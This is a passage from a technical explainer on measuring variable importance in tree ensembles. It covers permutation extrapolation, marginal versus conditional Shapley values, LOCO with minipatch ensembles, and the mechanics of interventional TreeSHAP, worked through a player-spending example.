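Changing S while keeping 7 days and 3 purchases can produce a player unlike any in the training data. This is more likely the more strongly the variables are correlated. For example, if a model uses both sex and pregnancy status, replacing pregnancy status at random would require predictions for pregnant men.

A tree gives an answer even for impossible cases, because its leaves cover every combination of values. Suppose only 3 of 1,000 training players were active and had at most 2 messages. The leaf value of 2 in tree 1 would then depend on only those three players, as would 6 of the 8 dollars attributed to S. Many libraries let users set a minimum number of cases per leaf, which would prevent such a small leaf. But the tree might then split at 4 messages instead of 2, and an active player with no messages would get an average mostly from players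 with 3 or 4.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested how much this matters for permutation importance. That method shuffles one variable's values among the cases and measures how much the model's error rises. Each case keeps its other values and receives the shuffled value of a randomly chosen case, just as in the comparison with a background sample. They simulated data in which they knew the right answer:

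y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5·x₇ + 0.8·x₈ + 1.2·x₉ + 1.5·x₁₀ + noise

Each variable was uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and the noise was small, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variables were independent except x₁ and x₂, whose correlation parameter was either 0 or 0.9. In each simulation, Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear model on 2,000 cases. They report 50 simulations in the text but mention 10 models in a figure caption.

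With no correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the variables correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient. They also frequently ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₉, whose coefficient is larger. The linear models still ranked the variables correctly, so the error required both correlation and a model flexible enough to behave differently where it had no data.

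Hooker and Mentch also varied the correlation and the number of cases, this time giving x₁ and x₂ coefficients of only 0.8. In small samples, even a modest correlation made the two variables look more important than x₃, x₄ and x₅. With more data, this effect disappeared for weak correlations. It was more persistent for strong ones, although the ranks of x₁ and x₂ fell as the data grew to 5,000 cases.

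A simpler simulation shows how a forest can rely on an irrelevant variable. The outcome was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ had no effect but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 cases and repeated this 100 times. The forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x₁ where there were data, but they also depended on x₂ elsewhere.

For example, if a case has both variables at 0.9 and x₂ is lowered to 0.1, the true expected outcome stays at 0.9, but no training cases are nearby. In some trees, the altered case shares a leaf with training cases that are high on both variables, and the output is near 0.9. In others, it shares a leaf with cases that are low on both, and the output is near 0.1. If half the trees gave each output, the forest's prediction would fall to about 0.5, even though x₂ is irrelevant.

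The same paper gives a real example of a forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 14 variables. Temperature ranked as important when the researchers shuffled it and used the existing model, but as quite unimportant when they retrained the model on the shuffled data. The data set also records how warm it feels, which probably let the retrained model make up for the lost temperature information. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), the final version of the paper, states in its subtitle that variable importance "requires at least one more model". The extra model can be a retrained one or a model of how the variable depends on the others.

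For a single prediction, a simpler precaution is to use only reference values that occur among similar cases. Hooker and Mentch do something similar when they mark the part of each ICE curve that the data support, but they warn against averaging only those parts into a partial dependence curve. Different players would contribute to the average at different values of S, so the curve could show the effect of days played as if it were the effect of messages.

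Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose three replacements for unrestricted permutation that reduce or eliminate extrapolation. One draws the new values conditionally on the other variables.

### True to the model or true to the data

The forests in the simpler simulation did change their output when x₂ changed, and researchers disagree about whether an attribution should show this. A marginal attribution does, while a conditional one uses only realistic replacements, so it largely avoids regions without data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls the marginal approach true to the model and the conditional approach true to the data.

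Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal approach by distinguishing a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the algorithm. A player's real messages and days may rise together, but an analyst can enter a different number of messages without changing the number of days. To find out what the algorithm does with one input, the analyst should therefore leave the distribution of the other inputs unchanged. This argument concerns only cause and effect inside the computer, so it requires no assumptions about how messages affect players.

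Consider two yes-or-no variables, coded 1 and 0, that are always equal and are each 1 half the time. The model's output equals the first variable and doesn't depend on the second. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 1/2 above the average, so there is 1/2 to attribute. Under the conditional approach, learning that the second variable is 1 reveals that the first is too, which raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. Learning the second variable after the first doesn't change the expected output. A Shapley value averages over the two orders, so the second variable receives (1/2 + 0)/2 = 1/4, half of the total. Under the marginal approach, it receives zero.

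The sub-tree difference does not have this problem, even if the analyst draws the reference value conditionally, because the other inputs keep their actual values. A variable that the model does not use gets credit only in comparisons where a related variable is also absent. For variables that the model uses, the two approaches can still give different amounts, such as the 4.8 and 2.2 dollars for S.

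Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, but it received conditional credit because it was correlated with the other variables, whose shares shrank. They suggest that conditional attributions could reveal when a lender's model leaves out a sensitive characteristic but still relies on it through correlated variables. They acknowledge other ways to find such substitutes, such as examining the correlations directly.

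The best argument for the conditional approach comes from research that uses a model only to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep a few variables from each correlated group and drop the rest. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would not want to miss one just because the lasso kept a correlated one instead. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal ones.

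Changing the model worked about as well as using conditional Shapley values. When Chen and colleagues used an elastic net, which spreads weight across correlated variables, marginal Shapley values also recovered more of the true genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the calculations for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

Chen and colleagues prefer the marginal approach for loan applicants who want to know how to change a decision. They trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loan data, ranked each applicant's variables by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to their means, one after another. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted log-odds of default much faster. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal Shapley value is exactly the change from setting a variable to its mean. The numerical tests by Janzing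 and colleagues have a similar weakness, because they measure errors against the coefficient times the distance from the mean, which is the marginal Shapley value. Both experiments show how far conditional values can differ from a model's behavior, but they don't establish which question an analyst should ask. Both also use linear models, which don't show the odd behavior of forests in regions without data.

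The disagreement persists in recent work. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal approach as dominant, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional one as standard. The marginal approach seems to be more common in software, since recent versions of TreeSHAP use it by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). That paper still recommends the conditional approach for finding which variables carry information about the prediction in the population that produced the data.

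Marginal attributions may also be easier to understand. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) studied how people judge Shapley explanations. Analysts rated one variant clearest, which draws every absent variable independently, even though it produces more unrealistic combinations than the usual marginal approach. The two methods are the same when only one variable is absent, as in the sub-tree difference.

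The choice may matter less for ranking variables than for explaining one person's prediction. In the larger student data set that Padi and colleagues used, ten of the 78 pairs of variables had a correlation of at least 0.40. The overall rankings still hardly changed between two versions of TreeSHAP that average out absent variables differently. A ranking combines the results for many students, so it can stay the same even when the amounts attributed to the variables for one student change considerably.

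## Leaving the variable out of the ensemble

So far, "with and without S" has meant running the same trees on two values of S. It can also mean comparing trees that use S with trees that don't. The crudest way is to delete every tree that splits on S and measure how far the prediction falls. In the example, deleting trees 1 and 2 leaves 10 + 4 = 14 dollars, a drop of 11 instead of 8.

### What else disappears with a deleted tree

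The extra 3 dollars are what the two trees would output for this player even with no messages. Tree 1 would output 2 of them because the player is active, so those 2 belong to A. Tree 2 outputs at least 1 dollar for every player, so that dollar is part of the model's constant.

The mistake is easier to see for a player with 7 days, 3 purchases and no messages. The full model predicts 17 dollars and the model without the two trees predicts 14, so deletion would attribute 3 dollars to messages this player never received.

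The size of the error is also arbitrary. Suppose training had moved 5 dollars from the constant into tree 2, so that the constant was 5 and tree 2 gave 6 or 8 instead of 1 or 3. Every player's prediction would stay the same, as would the sub-tree difference of 8, but deleting the two trees would leave 5 + 4 = 9, a drop of 16.

Boosting adds another problem, because each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Suppose an early tree adds 8 dollars for anyone with more than 2 messages, which is too much for inactive players, and a later tree that splits only on A subtracts 3 dollars for inactive players. If an analyst deletes the early tree, the later one still subtracts the 3 dollars, correcting an error the model no longer makes. Removing trees from the end of the sequence avoids this problem, since the first 50 trees are exactly the model after 50 rounds of training, but trees that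 use S can appear anywhere in the sequence.

Removing trees causes less trouble in a random forest, because each tree is a complete forecast. If the analyst removes any of them and divides the sum of the rest by the number that remain, the result is still a forecast on the right scale.

### When trees without S make a fair comparison

In a standard forest, the trees without S are not a random selection, because the algorithm draws new candidate variables at every split. If a third of the variables are candidates each time, S has about a 1 in 3,300 chance, or (2/3)²⁰, of never being a candidate in a tree with 20 splits. In a forest of 500 such trees, nearly every tree without S is one in which S was a candidate but another variable gave a better split each time. This happens more often in samples where S looks weak by chance, or where a related variable provides similar information. Comparing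 trees with and without S would therefore mix the contribution of S with the reasons some trees don't use it.

The comparison is fair if the algorithm draws the variables once per tree, before using any outcomes. Whether a tree can use S then depends only on chance. *Model-Agnostic Confidence Intervals for Feature Importance* (Gan, Zheng and Allen, 2022) uses this design, training each member of an ensemble on a "minipatch", a small random selection of rows and variables. The members can be any kind of model. With decision trees, the result is a variant of the random forest.

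XGBoost can limit each tree to a random selection of columns, but this is not enough to remove the influence of S from trees built without it. In boosting, a tree without S still fits the errors left by earlier trees that had it, so its output depends on S indirectly.

### LOCO measures lost accuracy

Leave one covariate out, or LOCO, compares two models' errors on new cases. The full model uses all the variables, and the reduced model comes from the same training procedure without S:

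LOCO for S = average error without S − average error with S

The LOCO average measures lost accuracy, not the share of any one prediction that is due to S. Suppose the full model predicts 22 dollars for each of two players and the reduced model predicts 19. One player spends 24 dollars, so leaving out S raises the error from 2 to 5. The other spends 18, so leaving out S lowers the error from 4 to 1. S raised both predictions by 3 dollars, but it contributes +3 to the LOCO average for one player and −3 for the other. The calculation also requires the actual outcome, so an analyst can't do it for a player whose spending is unknown.

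The original procedure splits the data in two, trains both models on one part and compares their errors on the other. This leaves fewer cases for training and for testing, and requires training again for every variable of interest.

### Getting the reduced model from the same ensemble

With minipatches, the reduced model is already there. It is the average of the members that didn't have S. Gan and colleagues also avoid splitting the data, by predicting each case only with members that didn't train on it. For trees, the procedure is:

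```
TRAINING
repeat K times:
    draw n of the N rows and m of the M variables at random
    grow a tree on those rows, using only those variables

IMPORTANCE OF S
for each training case i:
    full    = average prediction for i from trees grown without row i
    reduced = average prediction for i from trees grown without row i
              and without S
    d[i]    = |y[i] - reduced| - |y[i] - full|
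importance = mean of d
interval   = importance ± z * (standard deviation of d) / sqrt(N)
```

For a 90% confidence interval, z is 1.645. In most of their simulations, Gan and colleagues set n and m to the square roots of N and M and train 10,000 members. With 500 cases and 200 variables, each tree gets about 22 cases and 14 variables, so about 93% of the trees don't have S.

Only averaging remains after training, so the time saved can be large. In a simulation of this size, computing intervals for all 200 variables took 24 seconds with minipatch trees and 739 seconds with the split-and-retrain procedure, which used forests of 200 trees. With ridge regression, a form of linear regression that shrinks the coefficients, the times were 21 and 24 seconds respectively, because retraining is quick.

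The scores need careful reading, because their size depends on how often the trees get S. If q is the share of trees that have it, then on average:

full = q × (trees with S) + (1 − q) × (trees without S)

full − reduced = q × [(trees with S) − (trees without S)]

With 14 of 200 variables per tree, q is 7%. Even if the trees with S predict 10 dollars more for some player than the trees without it, the full and reduced predictions differ by only 70 cents.

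For linear regression on independent variables with a variance of 1, Gan and colleagues derive that the score is approximately 2q(β² − b) with squared error and small minipatches, where β is the variable's own coefficient and b is the average squared coefficient of the others. A useless variable therefore gets a slightly negative score, because it takes a place in the minipatch that a more useful one could have had.

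The confidence interval is for the importance of S to this particular ensemble, trained on these data with these settings. Gan and colleagues prove that its coverage approaches the stated level as the number of cases grows. Their conditions include small minipatches, many members and a limit on how much the members' predictions can differ. For a useless variable, the full and reduced predictions are almost identical, so the variance of the differences d can shrink towards zero, and the normal approximation used in the proof then fails. Widening the interval by a small amount that depends on the sample size fixes this.

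Gan and colleagues also tested how well the intervals identify the real predictors. In a linear simulation with ten real predictors among 200 variables, minipatch trees scored 0.93 and the split-and-retrain procedure with random forests scored 0.00, on a scale where 1 means finding exactly the right set. In a nonlinear simulation, the split-and-retrain procedure did slightly better, scoring 0.73 against 0.68 for minipatch trees.

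### Drawing the useful variables more often

Small minipatches can make the ensemble a poor predictor. Suppose only 5 of 500 variables matter and each tree gets 24 of the 500. About 78% of the trees then have none of the five. The average still includes those trees, which heavily dilutes the signal from the five variables.

*LOCO-AdaMP* (Cheng and Zheng, 2026) addresses this by training in several rounds. In the first round, every variable has the same chance of being in a minipatch. The algorithm then computes the LOCO scores and gives variables with higher scores a better chance in the next round. It shifts the scores to make them all positive, caps the highest, and rescales them into probabilities that sum to the desired number of variables per tree. The cap keeps any variable from appearing in nearly every tree, so some trees are always built without it. The algorithm still draws rows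 uniformly at random in every round. The last round supplies both the predictions and the confidence intervals.

The sampling rule comes from *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (Liu and Zheng, 2026), which uses it to select relevant variables. Cheng and Zheng keep the ensemble as a predictor and ask whether the confidence intervals are still valid. They may not be, because the trees that predict for player i are no longer independent of player i. Those trees didn't train on player i's row, but the row helped determine which variables they got.

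They prove that the coverage still approaches the stated level as the number of cases grows. The main step is showing that removing one case changes the sampling probabilities too little to matter. The theorem applies to squared error and numerical outcomes, and it allows more variables than cases. It requires that outcomes and predictions are bounded, that every round has enough minipatches, and that the least important variables were not drawn heavily in earlier rounds. The members must also be stable, meaning that replacing one training case doesn't change their predictions much.

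The stability condition is a weak point for trees. Cheng and Zheng derive strong stability for ridge regression and a related kernel method. If a member's predictions can only be assumed to be bounded, the theorem requires each minipatch to have far fewer than √N rows (about 14 when N is 200). The simulations with 200 cases use 69 rows per minipatch. So for trees, the evidence that the intervals work at such settings comes more from the simulations than from the theorem.

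Those simulations have 200 cases, 50 or 500 variables and five real predictors, whose coefficients in the linear version range from 2.5 down to 1. Cheng and Zheng ran five rounds, with 2,000 members in each of the first four and 10,000 in the last, and repeated each simulation 100 times:

- **Prediction:** The adaptive ensemble had the lowest error of all the LOCO methods in every setting. In many settings, it also predicted better than a conventional model trained on all the data.
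- **Coverage:** The 90% intervals mostly contained the true score about as often as they should, but coverage fell below 90% in a few settings. Cheng and Zheng attribute this to error in their approximation of the true score. After they adjusted for it, coverage was as stated in almost all settings.
- **Weak predictors:** The method detected weak effects more often than uniform minipatches or data splitting did, while flagging a variable with no effect less than 10% of the time, as intended.

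The adaptive scores are also larger than those from uniform minipatches, as expected from the formula with q. A strong predictor's q might rise from 7% in the first round to 80% in the last, which raises its score even though its relationship with the outcome is the same. The sizes of scores from the two methods therefore can't be compared.

Cheng and Zheng also applied the method to data from 507 people in two long-running studies of aging. They used the activity of 86 genes in brain tissue taken after death to predict each person's cognition score. Over ten random splits, each with 70% of the data for training, the adaptive ensemble's test error was about 20–30% lower than the other LOCO methods' error. The adaptive ensemble selected two genes in all ten splits and a third in one. Data splitting and four other importance methods selected no gene in five or more splits, although uniform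 minipatches also selected a few genes consistently.

A random forest that used only the two genes had the lowest error of any forest in the comparison, which tested up to 50 top-ranked genes from each method. This is encouraging, but any two of the training sets share about 70% of their people, so the splits are not independent replications and some agreement between them is expected.

### Using a variable and needing it

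The earlier example of message notifications showed that a model can rely on a variable it doesn't need. Suppose tree 2 splits on notifications, which always equal S, instead of on S. The predictions stay the same. Setting S to 0 now changes only tree 1's output, which gives a difference of 6. Setting notifications to 0 changes only tree 2's output, which gives a difference of 2. Setting both to 0 gives a difference of 8.

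After retraining, either column can stand in for the other, so removing one need not cost any accuracy, while removing both does.

The message counts from the previous section can be used to calculate how much the mean squared error rises when both columns are left out. This calculation assumes that the model's predictions match players' true average spending and that the other variables provide no information about messages beyond whether a player is active. A model without either column can then use only the average effect of messages among active players and among inactive players. The part of spending that depends on messages has a variance of 9.16 among active players and 0.31 among inactive players. With 40% of players active, the mean squared error rises by 0.4 × 9.16 + 0.6 × 0.31 = 3.85.

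| Column changed or removed | Sub-tree difference for the player | Rise in mean squared error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Messages (S) | 6 | 0 |
| Notifications | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 8 | 3.85 |

An auditor checking how the current model uses the messages column needs the 6, while a manager deciding whether the company can stop collecting that column needs the 0. Each of the two zeros applies only to dropping one column by itself, and dropping both would make the model worse.

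Minipatch LOCO also leaves S out, but here it gives both columns a positive score instead of zero. With 14 of 200 variables per tree, about 13.5% of the trees have messages, notifications or both. Among the trees without S, only about 7% have notifications, so the reduced ensemble contains less of the signal and predicts worse. Gan and colleagues see this as an advantage, since it keeps two useful variables from hiding each other's importance. For linear regression, they show that the scores of two strongly correlated variables depend on the average of their coefficients.

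The drawback is that a useless variable can get some of the credit for a useful one's effect. In a simulation where the tested variable had a correlation of 0.5 with a real predictor, minipatch LOCO and several other methods flagged it too often when its own effect was zero.

Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, explain how such a score relates to the information that a variable carries in the population. They compare the importance of S to a fitted ensemble with the accuracy that the best possible model would lose without S. For squared error, the gap between the two is:

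fitted importance − population importance = (distance of the reduced model from the best reduced model) − (distance of the full model from the best full model)

Each distance is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. In the example with notifications, the population importance of S is zero, but Minipatch LOCO is positive because the reduced ensemble is further from the best possible predictions than the full one is. The gap becomes negligible if both fitted models approach the best possible ones quickly enough.

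The choice of reduced model matters for the adaptive version too. Cheng and Zheng want to explain the ensemble they have, so they keep the sampling probabilities from the full ensemble and average the trees that didn't get S. If they had rerun all the rounds without S, notifications would probably have gained a higher score and a higher probability. Rerunning would be more relevant to a company deciding whether to drop the column.

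If several variables measure nearly the same thing, the analyst can leave them out together. Zhao and Williamson do this with minipatches by averaging only the members trained without any variable in the group. Large groups need a large ensemble because fewer trees exclude the whole group. With 14 of 200 variables per tree, only about 22% of the trees have none of the variables in a group of 20.

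### Whether Shapley importance adds much to LOCO

Another way to handle overlapping variables is Shapley importance, which leaves S out of many different models instead of only the full one. It values each set of variables by how accurately the best possible model predicts from those variables alone, then averages the gain from adding S over all the orders in which variables can be added. Unlike the SHAP values of a single prediction, Shapley importance divides up accuracy.

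Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, argue that Shapley importance adds little to LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out). For squared error, the gain from adding a variable to a coalition is that variable's LOCO score in the model containing it and the coalition. Shapley importance is therefore a weighted average of LOCO scores over all the submodels that include the variable. With 20 variables, that means more than 500,000 scores for each variable. Analysts sample from these scores, but the number they need for accurate estimates grows in proportion to the number of cases, which could mean training thousands of models.

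They also dispute the claim that Shapley importance solves the problem of correlated variables. Their argument uses a linear model in which the variable of interest has one coefficient and all the others share another. The table shows the results for ten variables, each with a variance of 1:

| Coefficient of the variable of interest | Coefficient of each other variable | Relationship between the variables | LOCO | Shapley importance |
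|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Independent | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Identical | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Identical | 0 | 8.1 |

Identical variables get equal credit, as in the earlier example with two of them, so each of the ten gets a tenth of the total. In the second row, the only variable with an effect gets 0.1. In the last row, a variable with a coefficient of zero gets 8.1, because the others together explain a variance of 9² = 81.

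The paper's formula for the last row would give 100. This must be a mistake, since one variable can't receive more than the total of 81, and a more general formula earlier in the paper gives 8.1. Using 8.1 makes the example less dramatic but doesn't change the argument.

Verdinelli and Wasserman also question the axioms that make the Shapley value unique. One axiom requires the scores to add up to the total, but they see no reason why importance should be additive when variables interact. The axioms also give weight to every smaller model, most of which predict too badly to be used. A LOCO score of 7.2 means that prediction error rises by 7.2 when the variable is left out, but a Shapley importance of 7.2 has no direct meaning.

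These are good reasons to prefer LOCO for deciding which variables a model needs. They are less convincing for the two identical columns in the games company's data, where LOCO gives zero to each and Shapley importance at least shows that both carry information. Verdinelli and Wasserman concede that averaging over smaller models can partly reduce the distortion from correlation. Their objections to additivity are also weaker when dividing up a single prediction, because the shares then have to add up to a total.

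They recommend dividing LOCO by the part of the variable's variance that the other variables can't predict. In a linear model, this gives the squared coefficient at any correlation short of perfect. If another variable is an exact copy, LOCO and the unpredictable variance are both zero, so the ratio is undefined.

They also considered a version that estimates what LOCO would be if the variable were independent of the others. This version removes the distortion but requires predictions for combinations of values that rarely or never occur, the same difficulty Hooker and Mentch found with permutation.

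Even the recommended version can give inaccurate estimates with random forests. In a simulation with 21 correlated variables, Verdinelli and Wasserman found that standard forests underestimated the importance of a variable with a linear effect, and that the error grew with the correlation. They got much better estimates by fitting a linear regression first and training the forest on its residuals.

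### Giving credit to every column that carries the signal

In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) treat the disagreement as one about purpose. They consider LOCO appropriate for choosing which variables to collect, because a variable that repeats what others already provide is redundant. They propose a different measure for describing which columns carry the predictive signal.

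Their method converts the correlated variables into new, independent ones and measures how much each new variable contributes to the prediction. It then assigns this importance to the original variables according to how strongly each varies with the new variable. The analyst trains the prediction model only once, because the method doesn't need a reduced model for each variable.

Suppose spending rises by 3 dollars per message and 1 dollar per notification, and the message and notification columns are identical with a variance of 1. LOCO gives both columns a score of zero. In the paper's treatment of this case, one new variable contains all the information, and each column gets a score of (3 + 1)² = 16. The two scores add up to twice the variance that the columns explain together, so they are not shares of a total.

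The result also depends on how the analyst constructs the independent variables. Du and colleagues start from an older linear regression formula that divides the explained variance among correlated variables. As the correlation between the two columns approaches 1, that formula gives each column 8 instead of 16. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method defines a family of measures and that the analyst has to specify which one.

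Du and colleagues warn that a high score is not evidence that a model needs the variable. A high score also doesn't mean that the model uses it. If spending rose by 4 dollars per message and the model ignored notifications, both columns would still get 16, but the sub-tree difference for notifications would be zero.

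## Sharing joint effects between variables with Shapley values

In the last example, two identical columns received scores that added up to twice the variance they explain together. Sub-tree differences can also add up to too much. The prediction for the explained player is 14 dollars higher than for the earlier newcomer, who has no messages, 2 days and no purchases. Replacing only the player's messages with the newcomer's lowers the prediction by 8 dollars, replacing only the days lowers it by 8, and replacing only the purchases lowers it by 4, which adds up to 20 dollars instead of 14.

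An analyst could also start from the newcomer and raise each value alone to the player's. That adds 2 dollars for messages, 2 for days and 4 for purchases, a total of only 8.

### Joining first and joining last

Both totals come from the same eight predictions, one for each coalition of variables held at the player's values while the rest stay at the newcomer's:

| Variables at the player's values | Prediction |
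|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| S | 13 |
| A | 13 |
| B | 15 |
| S and A | 21 |
| S and B | 17 |
| A and B | 17 |
| S, A and B | 25 |

The sub-tree difference for S is 25 − 17 = 8, which is the marginal contribution of S when it joins after A and B. When S joins first, its marginal contribution is 13 − 11 = 2.

The interaction in tree 1 accounts for the whole discrepancy. That tree outputs 8 with both S and A at the player's values, 2 with only A, and 0 with only S or neither, so the interaction is 8 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 6. The last-place differences include these 6 dollars twice, once for S and once for A, so they sum to 20 instead of 14. The first-place differences omit them and sum to 8.

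*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) treats removing a variable from the full set, adding it to the empty set and calculating its Shapley value as separate ways to summarize the same model. The first two are simple differences with clear meanings. The player's prediction would fall by 8 dollars without the messages, and the newcomer's would rise by 2 dollars with them. Neither set of differences adds up to the 14 dollars.

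### Averaging over the orders

The Shapley value averages a variable's marginal contribution over all the orders in which the variables can join. Three variables have six orders:

| Order of joining | S | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, A, B | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| S, B, A | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| B, S, A | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| A, S, B | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| A, B, S | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| B, A, S | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 4 |

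Every row adds up to 14, so the averages do too. The 6 dollars of interaction go to whichever of S and A joins later. Each joins later in half the orders, so each gets 3 of those dollars on average.

Listing the orders soon becomes impractical, but many of them lead to the same comparison. The usual formula therefore goes through the coalitions K that don't contain S:

φ(S) = Σ [k! (n − k − 1)! / n!] × [v(K and S) − v(K)]

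Here n is the number of variables, k is the number of variables in K, and v(K) is the prediction with the variables in K at the player's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in K join before S. With three variables, the fraction is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two, so S gets 2/3 + 8/6 + 2/6 + 8/3 = 5.

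Lloyd Shapley introduced the formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group of players in a game. He proved that it is the only rule with four properties, which Laberge and Pequignot state as follows:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gap.
- Symmetry: two variables that contribute equally to every coalition get equal shares.
- Dummy: a variable that never changes the output gets nothing.
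- Linearity: the shares for a sum of models are the sums of the shares for each model, and multiplying a model by a number multiplies its shares by the same number.

In the example, these properties determine the answer without averaging. Tree 3 uses only B and no other tree uses B, so linearity, dummy and efficiency give B 4 dollars. That leaves 10 for S and A. Each raises the newcomer's prediction to 13 on its own and to 17 alongside B, so symmetry gives them 5 each.

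### Why the other trees still drop out

Trees that never split on S contribute nothing to its Shapley value because of linearity and the dummy property. They also contribute nothing to the sub-tree difference.

Laberge and Pequignot also prove that an analyst can ignore a tree's dummies when calculating the other variables' shares. Two coalitions that differ only by a dummy give the same comparison, and their weights add up to the smaller coalition's weight in a game without that dummy. In tree 1, where B is a dummy, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/3 and the coalition of B alone has a weight of 1/6. These add up to 1/2, the weight of the empty coalition in a game with only S and A.

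Tree 1 is therefore a game with two variables. S adds nothing if it joins first and 6 if it joins after A, so its share is the average, 3. A adds 2 if it joins first and 8 if it joins after S, so its share is 5. In tree 2, S gets the whole difference of 2, so its total over both trees is 3 + 2 = 5, as before.

### How interventional TreeSHAP works

A tree that uses 20 variables still has more than half a million coalitions that exclude S. Interventional TreeSHAP avoids listing them by computing each leaf's contribution directly. Lundberg and colleagues published the algorithm in 2020 without a proof, and Laberge and Pequignot later supplied one.

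The algorithm compares the explained input x with one reference case z. On the path from the root to a leaf, every step from a split into one of its branches is one of four types:

| Type of step | x takes this branch | z takes this branch |
|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | No |
| Z | No | Yes |
| F, for "flow" | Yes | Yes |
| B, for "blocked" | No | No |

A mixture of x and z takes some of its values from x and the rest from z. No mixture can get through a blocked step, so a leaf behind one contributes nothing. Every mixture gets through an F step, so F steps don't affect the shares. A mixture gets through an X step only if the split variable's value comes from x, and through a Z step only if it comes from z.

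For each leaf, the algorithm puts the variables with X steps in one set and those with Z steps in another. A mixture reaches the leaf only if all the variables in the X set come from x and all those in the Z set come from z. If a variable is in both sets, no mixture reaches the leaf.

Among the coalitions of these variables, only the one equal to the X set leads to the leaf. The last variable to complete it gains the leaf's value, and a variable from the Z set that joins next loses the value again. If the X set has a variables, the Z set has b and the leaf's value is w, the shares are:

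- for each variable in the X set: + w × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!
- for each variable in the Z set: − w × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!

For tree 1, with the newcomer as the reference case, this gives:

| Leaf value | X set | Z set | Share for S | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | S | −1 | 1 |
| 8 | A and S | None | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | | 3 | 5 |

S gets 4 − 1 = 3, as it did from averaging the orders.

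The algorithm builds the two sets while it moves down the tree:

```
VISIT(node, X, Z):
    if node is a leaf:
        add the shares given by the two formulas above
    else if x and z take the same branch:
        VISIT(that branch, X, Z)
    else if the split's variable is already in X:
        VISIT(the branch x takes, X, Z)
    else if the split's variable is already in Z:
        VISIT(the branch z takes, X, Z)
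    else:
        VISIT(the branch x takes, X plus the variable, Z)
        VISIT(the branch z takes, X, Z plus the variable)

start with VISIT(root, empty set, empty set)
```

The cases for a variable already in X or Z apply when that variable separates x and z a second time. Suppose tree 1 replaced the leaf for more than 2 messages with another split, which tested whether S is above 4. The player's 6 messages and the newcomer's 0 would again take different branches. But a mixture can reach this split only if it has the player's 6 messages, so the algorithm follows only the branch for 6.

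The work at each leaf is proportional to the number of variables in the two sets, instead of doubling with each added variable. The version in the shap package saves more time by passing the contributions back up the tree, so its running time for one reference case grows only with the number of nodes.

### Averaging over reference cases

An analyst who doesn't want to rely on one newcomer can average the shares over a background sample. With the player figures used earlier, only four kinds of reference player matter for tree 1:

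| Reference players | Share of all players | S in tree 1 | A in tree 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive, at most 2 messages | 47% | 3 | 5 |
| Inactive, more than 2 messages | 13% | 0 | 8 |
| Active, at most 2 messages | 8% | 6 | 0 |
| Active, more than 2 messages | 32% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 1.89 | 3.39 |

In the second row, the player and the reference player are on the same side of the threshold for messages, so A gets all 8 dollars. In the third row, tree 1 separates them only on messages, so S gets the full sub-tree difference of 6.

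Tree 2 adds 2 dollars to the share of S for the 75% of reference players with at most 4 messages, or 1.50 dollars on average over all reference players. This brings the total for S to 3.39 dollars. The average sub-tree difference over the same players is higher, at 4.80 dollars, because it attributes the whole interaction to S even when the reference player is also inactive. For the 47% of players in the first row, the Shapley value attributes 3 of the 6 dollars to A instead, which accounts for the difference of 1.41 dollars.

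### Other weights for the coalitions

Marginal contributions can also be averaged over random sets of variables instead of orders. Suppose each variable other than S joins independently with probability p. S always contributes 2 dollars through tree 2, and it contributes another 6 through tree 1 if A has joined, so its average contribution is 2 + 6p dollars.

With p = 0, this is the first-place contribution of 2, and with p = 1 it is the sub-tree difference of 8. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) uses the fact that averaging over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, which is 5 here. Setting p to 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally and is also 5 here.

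The two values agree whenever the contribution changes linearly with p. For a single reference case, the change is always linear if no path from root to leaf uses more than two different variables. The Shapley value is then halfway between the first-place and last-place contributions.

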